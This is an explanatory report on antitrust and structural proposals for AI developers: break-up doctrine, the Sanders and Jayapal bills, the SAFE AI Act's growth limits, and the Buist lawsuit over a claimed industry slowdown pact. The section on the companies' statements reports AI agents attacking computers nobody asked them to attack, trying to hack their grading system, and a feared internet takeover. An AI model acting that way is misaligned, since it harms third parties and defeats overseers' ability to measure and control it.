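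The exception for economies of scale would work very differently now than it did in 1968. Joe Bain, an economist who studied American manufacturing in the 1950s, had found that in most industries an efficient factory needed only a few percent of the national market. A firm cut to 12 percent of the market could therefore usually keep its costs low. Model training has no known size at which the gains from scale stop. Under the scaling relation, doubling the compute cuts a model's loss by about 3.4 percent, however large the developer already is. OpenAI could argue that splitting it into thirds would raise its models' loss by 5.6 percent, and a developer a tenth of its size could make the same argument. A court would have to decide whether such an increase was "substantial", and if it accepted increases this small, no developer would ever have to split.

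### Whether large firms earned their profits

Both plans assumed that concentration let firms overcharge. Economists had found higher profits in concentrated industries, and most blamed weak competition. Harold Demsetz of the University of California, Los Angeles, suggested instead in *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy* (1973) that some firms might have grown large and earned more because they had lower costs or better products.

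To test this, Demsetz used 1963 tax data for 95 American industries to compare the profits of small and large firms within the same industry. He measured profit plus interest as a percentage of assets. Small firms' profits should rise with concentration if big firms were keeping prices up, because small firms selling the same goods would get the high price too. If big firms were simply better, only their own profits should rise.

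| Four largest firms' share of sales | Industries | Return, firms with assets under $0.5 million | Return, firms with assets over $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 14 | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| 20–30% | 22 | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| 30–40% | 24 | 5.2% | 11.0% |
| 40–50% | 21 | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| 50–60% | 11 | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Over 60% | 3 | 5.3% | 23.1% |

The smallest firms earned no more in concentrated industries than elsewhere, while the largest firms earned a lot more. Demsetz concluded that breaking up the large firms would probably punish efficiency and raise costs.

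The 23.1 percent figure comes from only three industries, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Critics also attributed the small firms' low profits to their higher costs. Suppose a large firm can make a product for $6 and a small firm for $9. If the large firms keep the price at $10, small firms can enter the market and earn just $1 on each sale. If the large firms competed harder on price, it might be $7, and the small firms would not exist. Small firms can therefore earn ordinary profits even where large ones overcharge.

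The obvious test is to look at prices, because efficient firms should lower them and colluding firms should raise them. Leonard Weiss, who had argued against Demsetz at a 1974 conference, later collected price studies in *Concentration and Price* (1989). Most of them found higher prices in more concentrated markets. Both men were probably partly right, since large firms often have lower costs and concentration often raises prices somewhat.

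Demsetz's explanation fits the leading AI developers fairly well. They can charge more than makers of open-weight models mainly for jobs that the open models cannot do. That is a good reason not to break them up if the aim is lower prices. But if a developer is large because its systems are better than everyone else's, someone who wants to limit capability would see that as a reason to break it up.

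### Why neither plan became law

Robert Bork, who sat on Neal's task force, dissented on much the same ground as Demsetz. He thought a firm that kept a large share for years without mergers or unfair tactics must be serving customers well. Johnson received the report after deciding not to run again, and he did not act on it. The Nixon administration published it in 1969 but did not send Congress such a bill. Senator Fred Harris of Oklahoma introduced a version in 1971, but it did not pass.

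Hart held hearings for several years, but his bill never reached a vote on the Senate floor. It threatened many of the country's biggest companies at once, including the carmakers in his own state, and economists no longer agreed that breaking them up would help. The government's 1969 case against IBM was also showing how long it could take to restructure even one company. In 1976, the year Hart died, Congress instead passed a law requiring companies to report large mergers in advance, and named it partly after him.

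Competition from imports later achieved some of what Hart had wanted a court to do. General Motors' share of new car sales in the US fell from around 45 percent in the early 1970s to less than 20 percent by the 2010s. This supports the view that markets can weaken large firms, although American car buyers had to wait decades.

### Separating banks from other businesses

Congress has been more willing to restructure an industry by type of business than by market share. The Banking Act of 1933, usually called Glass-Steagall, made firms choose within a year between taking deposits and underwriting securities. It did not require proof that any particular bank had broken the law. J.P. Morgan & Co. kept its deposit business, and several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley in 1935.

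The law also separates banks from ordinary commerce. A bank that owned a steelmaker might lend to it cheaply and refuse loans to its competitors, and depositors could lose money if the steelmaker failed. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 therefore barred companies that owned at least two banks from most other kinds of business, but it did not restrict companies that owned only one. Hundreds of companies, including the owner of what is now Citibank, used this gap before Congress closed it in 1970.

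These rules changed ownership and lasted for decades. The ban on combining deposit-taking with securities business held for about half a century before regulators began to loosen it. In 1998 Citicorp merged with Travelers, which sold insurance and securities, and Congress repealed the main restrictions the next year. The separation of banking from commerce mostly survives. But neither rule stopped a bank from becoming enormous within banking.

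The same reasoning applies to a cloud company that owns an AI model, since it could give its own model the best chips and charge competing developers more. Two of the 2026 proposals would address AI companies' power by separating businesses, but they differ on which businesses to separate.

### Sanders's public stake

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to own half of every large AI company. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI. This includes receipts from AI data centres, the chips and other equipment in them, advanced robotics, and "AI services", which means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations.

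Every year the Treasury would lower the 10²⁵ threshold to account for better training methods, so that it kept covering models of about the same strength. If the compute needed for a given model halves every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib estimate, the threshold would be about 3.5 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.25 × 10²⁴ after two. The second figure is less than half of what DeepSeek used for V3. The adjustment would make compute a better proxy for a model's strength, but as capable models get cheaper, the law would cover more and more companies that are far behind the leaders, although the $200 million test would spare the small ones.

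The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require each covered company to pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50 percent of every class. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and a founder's 20 percent stake would fall to 10 percent. According to a summary of the bill, the fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and could pay out 5 percent of its value each year, or over $1,000 for everyone in the country.

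#### The public owner's powers

The president would appoint, with the Senate's consent, a seven-member commission to vote the shares and choose directors. The commission would have to promote public safety, worker welfare and fair competition, among other goals, even at the expense of profit. Half the votes are normally enough to block a decision but not to pass one. The commission could therefore block a merger, or perhaps a dangerous project if it came to a shareholder vote, but it could not run the company alone.

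This would be the most direct public control over capability in any of the ownership-based proposals. Because the commission would own half of each of several competing companies, an arrangement that usually raises concerns under merger law, the bill forbids it to vote in a way that coordinates their competitive conduct. The commission could try to delay a risky kind of model at one developer, but if it tried to do so at all of them, they could argue that it was coordinating the industry.

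The tax would probably affect future models more through company finances. Whenever a company issued new shares, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. Suppose a company worth $100 billion raises $10 billion from new investors. Without the matching rule, its existing private shareholders would go from 50 percent to 45.5 percent. With it, they would fall to 40.9 percent, because the Treasury would keep its half and they would bear all of the dilution. They would therefore give up about twice as much ownership to raise money for chips. Paying employees in shares would also dilute them more, for the same reason.

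The yearly payment could also take money that the companies would otherwise spend on chips. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion. The fund would own only shares in AI companies, and under the bill the payments must not require it to sell any, so dividends are the obvious source of money. If the companies paid the fund $350 billion in dividends, they would owe private shareholders the same amount, for a total of $700 billion a year.

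#### The separation rule in section 4

Section 4 of the bill requires the FTC to separate every covered company's AI business from its other businesses. After the separation, the AI company may not run, lend to or invest in any other kind of business, and it may not share directors or form joint ventures with companies outside AI. No company with another kind of business may hold it.

The rule separates AI businesses from a company's other businesses so that the public's half share covers only the AI business. One company could still own data centres, chips and models, because the definition of an AI business includes all three. The rule therefore would not address concerns about cloud companies favouring their own models.

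Existing companies would have only 90 days from enactment, whereas AT&T took almost two years to carry out its break-up.

The bill also does not define "artificial intelligence model" or say how much use makes a model run "at scale". A data centre counts if it draws more than 20 megawatts and has racks built for high power or liquid cooling, even if it mostly hosts ordinary websites. The bill does not define "held" either. If it covers any shareholding, a foundation or pension fund that has some other business might have to sell its shares in Nvidia. If it covers only control, Google could probably keep its minority stake in Anthropic.

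Sanders has published the bill, but the text has no bill number and leaves blank the space for the committee that would consider it.

### Jayapal's charters

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, published a framework for a National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026. It would require every AI company to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years. A new agency would license companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would have to approve larger ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

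The framework takes national banks as its model, but a federal agency has licensed those since the 1860s. The rule for large companies is more like the older practice in which state legislatures voted on each bank charter, which encouraged bribery and favouritism. New York and other states replaced that practice with general rules from the 1830s. Congress would also have many charters to consider. Several hundred AI start-ups worldwide were already worth $1 billion in 2025, according to the research firm CB Insights. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. A company that already had its charter might welcome such delays for its competitors.

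A company of any size could operate if Congress agreed, so the $1 billion line does not cap company size. The framework could change the industry's structure through its rule that a company may own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Jayapal wants to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. Chartered companies also could not take part in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail and banking. The framework prohibits cross-shareholdings, shared board members and exclusive bundles.

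Separation orders, a further power, target companies that use their dominance to suppress competitors or lock in users. These orders depend on conduct, so they are closer to ordinary monopolisation law. The ban on owning both levels is the no-fault rule, because it applies even to a company that has treated everyone fairly.

As Broadband Breakfast points out, the framework never defines "AI company". It might require a charter for a hospital that trains a model to read scans, or only for firms that sell models. The gap in the 1956 banking law came from a definition that was too narrow, while the framework has no definition yet. Jayapal had not introduced the framework as a bill by late November. Her Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021, a similar proposal, would have stopped dominant online platforms from owning businesses that created conflicts of interest. The House Judiciary Committee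 approved it, but the full House never voted on it.

### What four companies would give up

The table shows how the two separation rules would apply to Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Where a draft is unclear, the entry is based on the most natural reading.

| Company | Sanders: AI apart from other business | Jayapal: infrastructure apart from AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Shops and deliveries leave; cloud, chips and Nova models stay together | Cloud and chips part from Nova |
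| Google | Search, advertising and YouTube leave; cloud, chips and Gemini stay together | Cloud and chips part from Gemini, which also parts from search |
| OpenAI | Its consumer device business leaves; Microsoft may have to give up its stake | Any data centres or chips it owns leave, and perhaps ChatGPT's search feature |
| Anthropic | Google and Amazon may have to give up their stakes | Any data centres it owns leave; Google and Amazon sell their stakes |

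**Amazon** would do reasonably well under Sanders's rule. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, made over half of the company's operating profit in 2024, so the AI company would keep the most profitable part of the business. The Nova models would keep the same chips and engineers. Under Jayapal's rule, Amazon would probably keep the cloud and spin off Nova, which could still rent Amazon's chips but would have to fund its next model itself. Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to other developers' models, and the framework does not make clear whether that is infrastructure or an AI system. It is also unclear whether a cloud company that owned no models would need a charter. If it did, Amazon would have to leave retail as well.

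Google could lose the most. Sanders's rule would let Gemini keep its chips but take away its main source of income. In 2024 the division that includes search, advertising and YouTube made an operating profit of about $121 billion, compared with $6 billion for the cloud division. The cloud business has grown since then, and investors have financed OpenAI and Anthropic without an advertising business, though they might be less willing to do so once the Treasury owned half. The next version of Gemini could therefore be somewhat weaker or come somewhat later. Waymo's driverless cars would probably stay with Gemini, because the bill's definition of advanced robotics seems to cover them.

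Under Jayapal's rule, Google would become at least three companies. The one with Gemini would be in roughly Anthropic's position, with strong models and rented chips. The split would remove some of the benefit Google now gets from having its chip designers and model developers plan together, but Anthropic's success with rented chips suggests that the loss would be tolerable.

Jayapal's ban on search would force **OpenAI** to remove web search from ChatGPT if that feature counts as taking part in search. The model would be just as capable but would have less information about anything recent. Otherwise OpenAI would lose little, since it owns few chips. Under Sanders's rule, its Stargate project could break the ban on joint ventures with companies outside AI, depending on how its partners reorganised.

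Anthropic would change least. It could keep its models and staff and still rent chips from Google and Amazon if the contracts were not exclusive. Its two cloud investors might have to sell their shares, and it would lose them as a source of new money.

All four would keep every model they had on the day of the separation. Any loss of capability would come later, from less money for chips or less cooperation between chip designers and researchers. The bank-style rule could even increase capability, because a company barred from every business but AI can do little with its profits except pay them out or spend them on more AI.

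Other parts of Jayapal's framework might restrict capability more than the separation would. AI companies would need permission to train on copyrighted works and federal approval to release high-risk systems. The approval rule would limit what the public could use but would not necessarily stop a developer from building a system.

### A limit on the growth of capability

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) would regulate AI systems rather than their ownership. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes federal safety requirements with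 civil penalties, and emergency powers over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. *A Framework for America's AI Future*, from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, includes his unrelated bill with the same short name, which is about AI-generated sexual abuse images.

The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. No antitrust statute has included such a power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) quote this clause in *The strongest AI bills yet* and call the draft the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI progress. CAISI could also require a set amount of human oversight, which in their view would let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would directly target the "intelligence feedback loop" that worries Korinek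 and Vipra.

Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal use and release. The government would then know if a developer was privately holding a far stronger model.

CAISI would still have to decide what to measure. A limit on inputs is easier to check than a limit on capability, but better methods would weaken it. If CAISI froze the compute for each training run and methods kept improving at Goldstein and Salib's rate, developers could still get the equivalent of nearly three times as much compute each year. A limit on capability would depend on tests that developers can game and that soon become too easy for new models.

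The form of the limit would also affect competition. Suppose the leader's model can finish 40-hour tasks and a follower's can finish 10-hour ones, and CAISI lets each developer double its figure once a year. After two years they are at 160 and 40 hours, so the leader is still four times ahead, and the limit stops the follower from catching up even if it knows how. CAISI could instead set one ceiling for everybody, starting at 40 hours and doubling yearly, which would slow the leader by the same amount. A follower that kept doubling every 3.6 months, METR's current estimate for the industry, would reach that ceiling and draw level with the leader in about ten months.

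Hashim and colleagues consider delay the draft's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. At METR's pace, a time horizon of 27 hours would double five times in that period, reaching 864 hours, or over five months of full-time work, before CAISI could set its first ordinary limit.

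Two competing bills would not limit growth. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for testing. Like the bill they compete with, they would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

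None of these proposals is law, and any that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be introduced in the new Congress. Democrats will then control both houses, which should help Sanders and Jayapal get a hearing. The SAFE AI Act already has one Republican sponsor, and its text was still open for comment in December.

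## The alleged agreement among developers to slow AI, and the lawsuit over it

The SAFE AI Act would let a federal agency limit how fast AI capabilities grow. In September 2026, the heads of several leading developers said they also wanted to slow down, and OpenAI said it would not wait for Congress. Within a week, four customers had sued the developers for conspiracy. Antitrust law can be a serious obstacle to an agreement among firms to build their models more slowly, though it does little to stop one firm from building a far better model.

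### What the companies said

Anthropic raised the idea in June 2026, when its research institute wrote that it expected to slow or pause its most advanced work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent such an arrangement. Before the September announcements, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might slow down and seek coordination with other developers, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*.

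On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

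Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He did not propose to stop training models. As a first step, Anthropic promised to give evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

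The second step raises the antitrust problems. Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. He also wrote in his essay that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. METR's estimates show roughly how much progress would have to slow. At the current pace, the longest time horizon of a public model would rise from 27 hours to 864 in 18 months. At the slower pace of early 2025, it would take 35 months. The slowdown would gain 17 months, but customers would notice it, because after one year they would have models that could complete 89-hour tasks instead of 272-hour ones.

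Altman promised the same day to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. By that night the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind had also agreed in public, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, had opposed slowing down.

On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. He added that pacing was not the same as stopping, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman*. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

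### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September. The plaintiffs are AI users from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The complaint alleges that the companies breached section 1 of the Sherman Act through a horizontal agreement (one between direct competitors) to slow the improvement of their products.

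The consumers argue that people who pay for AI subscriptions will get less for their money if the models improve more slowly, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not allege that the companies raised prices. They want a jury trial, an injunction against the agreement and treble damages, which are three times the proven loss.

The complaint relies entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan points out that the complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

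The consumers argue that Amodei would not have asked for a waiver unless he knew the companies were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. The first inference is weak, because careful companies often ask about the legality of things they have not done and may never do. Altman's remark is more damaging, because he seemed to say that OpenAI would proceed without the legal protection Amodei thought necessary.

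The damages may be modest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 million subscribers each pay $240 a year and a jury decides that the slowdown made the service worth 5 percent less. The loss is $12 per person, or $120 million in total, which antitrust law triples to $360 million. That is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue. Any one defendant could have to pay all of it, because US antitrust law gives a losing company no right to make its co-conspirators contribute. An injunction would matter more, since it could stop the companies from coordinating at all.

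The consumers will also have to show that they lost something. They sued six days after the essay appeared, before any slowdown could have affected a product they used, and METR's November estimates showed no sign that progress had slowed. For an injunction they need to prove only a threatened loss, so that part of the case is easier. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December 2026.

### Whether the companies agreed to anything

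An agreement under section 1 does not have to be written or binding. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which listed all eight names at the top. It asked them to make other cinemas charge at least 25 cents for later showings of major films. The distributors largely complied, and nobody produced evidence that they had discussed it with one another. The Supreme Court still found a conspiracy, because each distributor knew that the plan needed the others' participation and took part in it. An essay addressed to a whole industry is much like a letter that names all its recipients.

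Companies can act alike without agreeing to. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused the Baby Bells, the regional telephone companies, of agreeing to stay out of one another's regions. They quoted a chief executive who had said publicly that entering another company's territory might bring in quick money but would not be right. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, not just possible, and each company had its own reasons to stay in its region.

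A lawsuit over airline baggage fees shows how a case built on public statements can fail. In October 2008, AirTran's chief executive told investors that the airline would strongly consider charging for a first checked bag if Delta, its main competitor in Atlanta, did so. Delta announced a fee two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers sued, alleging that the airlines had conspired. The court rejected the airlines' first attempt to have the case dismissed, but in 2017 it ruled for them without a trial because the evidence was as consistent with independent decisions as with a conspiracy.

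The consumers in *Buist* have more evidence of an agreement than the telephone customers had. Competitors answered one another's proposals within hours, and OpenAI confirmed weeks of joint work. The developers can reply that the work concerned safety methods, that Anthropic made its commitment on evaluators independently, and that each company has its own good reasons to be careful after the Hugging Face incident. No known document limits the speed of development or sets consequences for a company that exceeds a limit. Lehane did not name SpaceXAI among OpenAI's partners, so the case against that company seems to depend mostly on Elon Musk's favourable response to the essay.

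These defences create a difficulty for anyone who wants the slowdown to work. If each developer remains free to speed up whenever it likes, the others have little reason to trust it. Suppose two developers each decide whether to slow down or race, and earn these invented profits, in billions of dollars a year:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 2, B earns 10 |
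| **A races** | A earns 10, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

Developer A earns more by racing whatever developer B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and earn 4. If they could bind themselves to slow down, each would earn 8 because they would spend less on chips and research. Felstead observes that an effective pause would require commitment, verification and consequences for cheating, and that a plaintiff needs the same three elements to prove an agreement.

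The same table would describe an ordinary price-fixing cartel if "slows" were replaced with "keeps prices high". But a cartel only costs its customers money, while a slowdown might also protect the public from an accident. Judges have to decide whether they may consider that possible benefit.

### Automatic illegality or the rule of reason

If the consumers prove an agreement, the court must decide whether to judge it under the rule of reason or treat it as automatically illegal. Judges usually treat agreements between competitors to limit output as automatically illegal, like price-fixing. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that such limits are so likely to harm competition that courts need not examine each one. The Court made an exception for the NCAA's limits on televised football because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some rules,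 but the NCAA still lost. AI developers would have trouble claiming the exception, since they already sell competing models without any joint rules.

The developers could argue instead that a slowdown does not limit output, because each company would still sell as much access to its current models as customers wanted and would only improve them more slowly. But the government has treated agreements about research as violations before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so no court ruled on whether the agreement was automatically illegal.

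The risk depends a good deal on how developers organise a slowdown. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares several versions.

| Version | Link between the developers | Risk under section 1 |
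|---|---|---|
| Each pauses voluntarily under public pressure | None | Low |
| All use the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Separate contracts with the auditor | Uncertain |
| All sign a pausing agreement | A direct promise to competitors | High, possibly automatic illegality |

Amodei's embedded evaluators could fall under either of the first two versions. If METR only reports its findings at Anthropic, and Anthropic decides what to do, there is no agreement with a competitor. But if a bad result at Anthropic obliges OpenAI to pause as well, METR's role would be much like that of the cinema chain in *Interstate Circuit*.

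Under the rule of reason, the consumers would have to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition in some market. Epoch AI estimates that the four defendants used about 84 percent of the compute of the five large American developers at the end of 2025, but only about a third of the world's. A court that gave more weight to competition from Meta and the Chinese developers would expect less harm. If the consumers showed substantial harm, the companies would have to show that the agreement benefited competition, and the consumers could respond that a less restrictive measure would achieve the same benefit.

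### Why safety may not count

The main obstacle at that stage is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics forbade them to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work on bridges and buildings that would endanger the public.

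The Supreme Court rejected this argument without asking whether it was true, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided, when it passed the act, that competition produces better results, including safer products, and judges may not decide that a particular industry would be better off without it. Under the rule of reason, a defendant can argue that a restraint helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. The Court also refused to make an exception for dangerous goods and services, because it thought that doing so would amount to repealing the statute.

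Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not their customers. The size of the harm is a real difference, but the point about bystanders is less persuasive. Most people who cross a bridge did not hire its engineer either, and that did not persuade the Court.

A better approach would be to describe safety as something customers want. If a serious accident would make businesses stop buying AI from everyone, a common safety standard might increase sales and help developers compete on quality. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had some success with a similar argument when it defended its agreement with the Ivy League universities to offer financial aid only according to need. In 1993 an appeals court ordered a fuller look at MIT's claim that the agreement widened students'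 choices by letting poorer ones attend. That reasoning would support joint testing of models more easily than a limit on their capability, because customers who want safer models do not usually want less capable ones.

### Standards and lobbying

Developers could present a slowdown as a safety standard. Competitors agree on standards for plugs, building materials and much else, and courts usually judge these agreements under the rule of reason, looking at how the group made its decision. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies recruited 230 people to attend the annual meeting of a fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring. They won the vote 394 to 390 but later lost in court. The Supreme Court accepted that private standards can benefit consumers, but only if the procedure keeps companies with a financial interest from biasing the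 result.

A rule requiring models to pass certain tests before release would look like a standard, especially if independent experts wrote the tests. If the rule instead capped how much a model could improve each year, it would look like a limit on output, whatever the companies called it. The testing rule might also slow progress, but some competition would remain because a developer that learned to make safe models sooner could release them sooner.

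The companies also have a constitutional right to petition the government. Competitors have been free to lobby jointly, even for selfish reasons, since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), a case about railways that had campaigned together for laws that hurt the trucking industry. Amodei and Altman could ask Congress together to limit the pace of AI development, but this right would not protect them if they imposed the limit themselves in the meantime. In 1983 about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C. refused new cases until the city raised their very low fees. Many people sympathised with them, and the city agreed, but the Supreme Court held in 1990 that their boycott was automatically illegal.

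Informal approval from officials would not help the developers much either. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It did not ask the companies to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Even if the president had encouraged a slowdown, *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) suggests that his encouragement would not have been enough. The oil companies in that case said that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court replied that only the procedure Congress had laid down could give them immunity.

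### The argument over an exemption

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for conversations, which might let engineers at OpenAI warn those at Anthropic about a dangerous training method. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, which would also let them decide together how fast to go, so they could coordinate a slowdown.

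The administration thinks the developers want protection from competitors. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted their sincerity in asking for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public.

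An exemption alone would do little to protect the leading companies from competitors. If four companies slowed down and nobody else did, Meta and the Chinese developers would soon catch up. The suspicion makes more sense if the requests for regulation and an exemption are considered together, as Ferguson did, because regulation could hold back outsiders while the exemption let the leaders divide the remaining market. But a company that sincerely feared an accident might also ask for both, since it could not know which it would get or how soon.

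In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse, although they too want a structure for safety talks until the federal government takes charge. Miller, a law firm partner, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Current US law provides some protection. A group of companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department, which may reply that it does not intend to sue. Customers can still sue, so such a letter would not have prevented *Buist*. Companies can also register a joint research project under a law that guarantees them the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. That would suit a shared laboratory for testing models, but the law does not generally cover promises to restrict a member's other research,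 which is the main purpose of a slowdown. The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers the most protection, because it lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The president's officials would have to sponsor the agreement, and they have shown no wish to.

Felstead wants the Justice Department and the FTC to state in new guidelines when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Several respondents to the agencies' inquiry earlier in 2026 asked for protection for joint safety work. Guidelines would make companies less nervous about sharing test results but would not bind courts or state attorneys general, who can bring their own cases.

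In the EU, companies have "nobody to ask", as Constantin puts it. Until 2004 they could notify the European Commission of an agreement and request an exemption. They must now judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions for one, although the Commission can offer informal guidance on new questions. One condition is that the agreement improves production or promotes technical progress, which would be hard to argue for an agreement to slow AI development.

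The EU's competition chief believes that competition reduces the risks of AI. It probably does where customers can see the fault, since a business will leave a developer whose agents delete its files. It does less to reduce dangers to people other than the customer, or dangers from research that a developer does with models it never sells. These dangers worry Amodei most, and a customer choosing between two chatbots has no way to reward the company that handles them better.

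### Why a statute is different

A law that limited capability would avoid most of these problems, because a company that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its competitors. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), in which landlords argued that the city's rent caps amounted to price-fixing. The Court rejected the argument because the city had imposed the caps and the landlords had merely obeyed. It added that if the landlords had agreed on the same rents among themselves, a wish to help their tenants would not have been a defense.

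Felstead argues that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers to stop work on a model that passed a certain level of capability. Courts would no longer have to decide whether safety justifies less competition, because Congress would have made that decision, as it should under *Professional Engineers*. A statute would also bind American developers that never joined a private agreement, and regulators could punish a company that cheated. The statute would not bind Chinese developers, but neither would a private agreement they had not signed.

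Amodei moved in this direction after September. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. Anthropic said it had taken first steps towards following these principles on its own. Proposing legislation and acting alone are both safer under section 1 than an agreement with OpenAI would be. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals got an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic. And a company that slows down alone still faces the problem shown in the table of profits.

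A statute limiting AI would protect developers that obeyed it, but they still could not safely agree to go more slowly than it required. The European Commission punished a comparable agreement in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement with Daimler about systems that clean diesel exhaust. The companies had the technology to make their cars cleaner than EU emission limits required, and they had agreed not to compete by doing so. The Commission treated this as a cartel, although the agreement did not concern prices.
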